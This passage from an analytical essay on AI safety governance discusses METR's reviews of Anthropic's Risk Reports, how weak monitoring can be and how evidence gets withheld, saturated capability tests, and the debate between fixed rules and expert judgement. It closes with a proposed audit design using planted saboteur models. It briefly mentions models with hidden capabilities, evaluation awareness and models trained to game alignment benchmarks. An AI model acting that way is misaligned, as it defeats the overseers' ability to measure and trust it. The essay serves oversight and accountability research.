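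The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their complaint is partly about an oracle's errors, because monitoring is an oracle, and partly about selection, because the public saw a better set of results than they did. Developers may have good reasons to withhold examples, such as to avoid teaching attackers how to evade a monitor, but they could still publish how many they withheld and the monitor's error rate with those examples included.

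The review itself is limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The reviewers agreed that risk was low, but they relied on informed judgement and ran no tests of their own.

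Anthropic's position is closer to METR's than the phrase "far from adequate" suggests. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, that evaluation awareness might be more common, and that some misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Its policy also allows an early case for safety to be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations", and by that standard the two organisations agree about the July models.

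They differ over the third claim. If evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than Anthropic believes, the company's alignment assessment may be much weaker evidence than it looks, and "very unlikely" is hard to justify. Listing a limitation is useful only if it lowers the stated confidence, and readers can't tell from a phrase like "very unlikely" how far Anthropic lowered its confidence.

### Saturated tests and hidden evidence

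METR's 2026 reviews of several other parts of Anthropic's safety case show how well the policy's division between evidence and conclusion works in practice. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) considered Claude Opus 4.6 under the headings "adequacy of information" and "analytical rigor", which match the policy's. It found most of the evidence clearly presented and identified some places where more analysis would help.

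In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. The reviewers did not think the argument adequately supported this conclusion. By August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", and its best task-based evaluations had saturated (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*).

A saturated test is one that the latest models pass almost every time. Like the easy items in item response theory, it provides very little information, and adding a thousand more tasks of the same difficulty would barely improve the developer's estimate of how much more the model can do. Saturated capability tests are also a problem for safety cases that rely on inability, which need tasks that the model fails.

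With the benchmarks exhausted, the assessment relied on other evidence, most of which is not public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviewers had extensive access to Anthropic's private data this time.

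METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

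METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions matter more. Outsiders lose little by trusting a competent reviewer when evidence has only one reasonable interpretation, but here a reader would want to know what the interpretations were and why METR preferred one of them.

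Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee a review of this kind. It requires a full external review only if the company itself concludes that a model covered by a Risk Report has passed the automated research threshold, and if the report's public version leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request one. The policy is stricter about who can do the review. Neither the organisation nor the people involved can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. They should also understand how evaluations can mislead.

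### The case for expert judgement

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was closer to a set of fixed rules. According to GovAI, it defined capability levels and the protections required at each, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced this structure in February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and complains that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

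Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The saturated research evaluations are good evidence for Amodei's side. If Anthropic had written those tasks into its policy as the official test of dangerous capability, the test would no longer distinguish between models. A developer also learns about new dangers, and a fixed list would omit them until somebody amended it.

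Fixed criteria are also easier to game. Yu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people use it as a target. A developer that knows which 400 prompts decide whether it may release a model can train the model on similar ones, even without meaning to cheat. Subsumption illustrated a milder version of this problem, since a stricter criterion guarantees better fault detection only if testers choose their tests without knowing the criterion. A developer would find it much harder to prepare for an expert who can ask for any test.

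The last argument for judgement is that some evidence doesn't fit a formula. METR's reviewers had to weigh ambiguous private data about how quickly a company's research was progressing. A rule based on two numbers and a threshold would have given a definite answer, but not necessarily a better one.

The main reply, from Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that safety standards can't develop if they have to rely on opaque judgement. She thinks it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing companies' safety claims, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She also notes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. This point supports the experts' suspicion of fixed tests, but it counts equally against an expert who relies on the same benchmarks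 without saying so.

Experts can be wrong for years without finding out if nobody records what they predicted and why. Because branch coverage is an explicit criterion, a software team learns that it misses certain faults when those faults eventually turn up. If the rule had been "stop testing when the senior engineer is satisfied", the team would have learned from each missed fault only that the engineer was wrong that time.

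Judgement can also be gamed. A company can choose what its reviewers see, how long they have and, within limits, who they are. At Anthropic, the people who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate also run the company or report to people who do, and they have strong reasons to want a release. Their decisions may still be honest, but an outsider has no good way to tell. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that current frameworks may work better as tools for companies' own use than for holding companies to account.

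### Fixing the conditions and leaving the tests open

Distinguishing fixed tests from fixed conditions on tests resolves much of this dispute. None of the repaired properties requires a particular benchmark. A developer can satisfy all of them while choosing new tasks every month, keeping the prompts secret, and asking experts to invent new attacks. It does have to decide in advance on the claim, the assumptions, the stopping rule, and how it will measure the errors of its judges and audits.

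Before an alignment audit, Anthropic could commit to citing a clean result only if its auditors also found at least 27 of 30 planted saboteurs, with few false alarms. Finding 27 of 30 would show, with 95% confidence, that the audit catches at least about three quarters of such saboteurs. The company could let the auditors use any method, without telling them which models were saboteurs. Training a model on the audit's prompts would be difficult because the auditors wouldn't have written them yet.

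Experts would still have to judge whether the planted saboteurs resembled real ones, and whether three quarters was good enough. If they decided halfway through that the test was badly designed and started again, the developer should publish the original conditions, the results so far and the reason for the change, so that outsiders can see whether it abandoned the test because of the design or because of the results. Anthropic already promises to explain when its safeguards depart from what it described in its previous Risk Report. It could extend that promise to its tests and still keep the flexibility Amodei wants.
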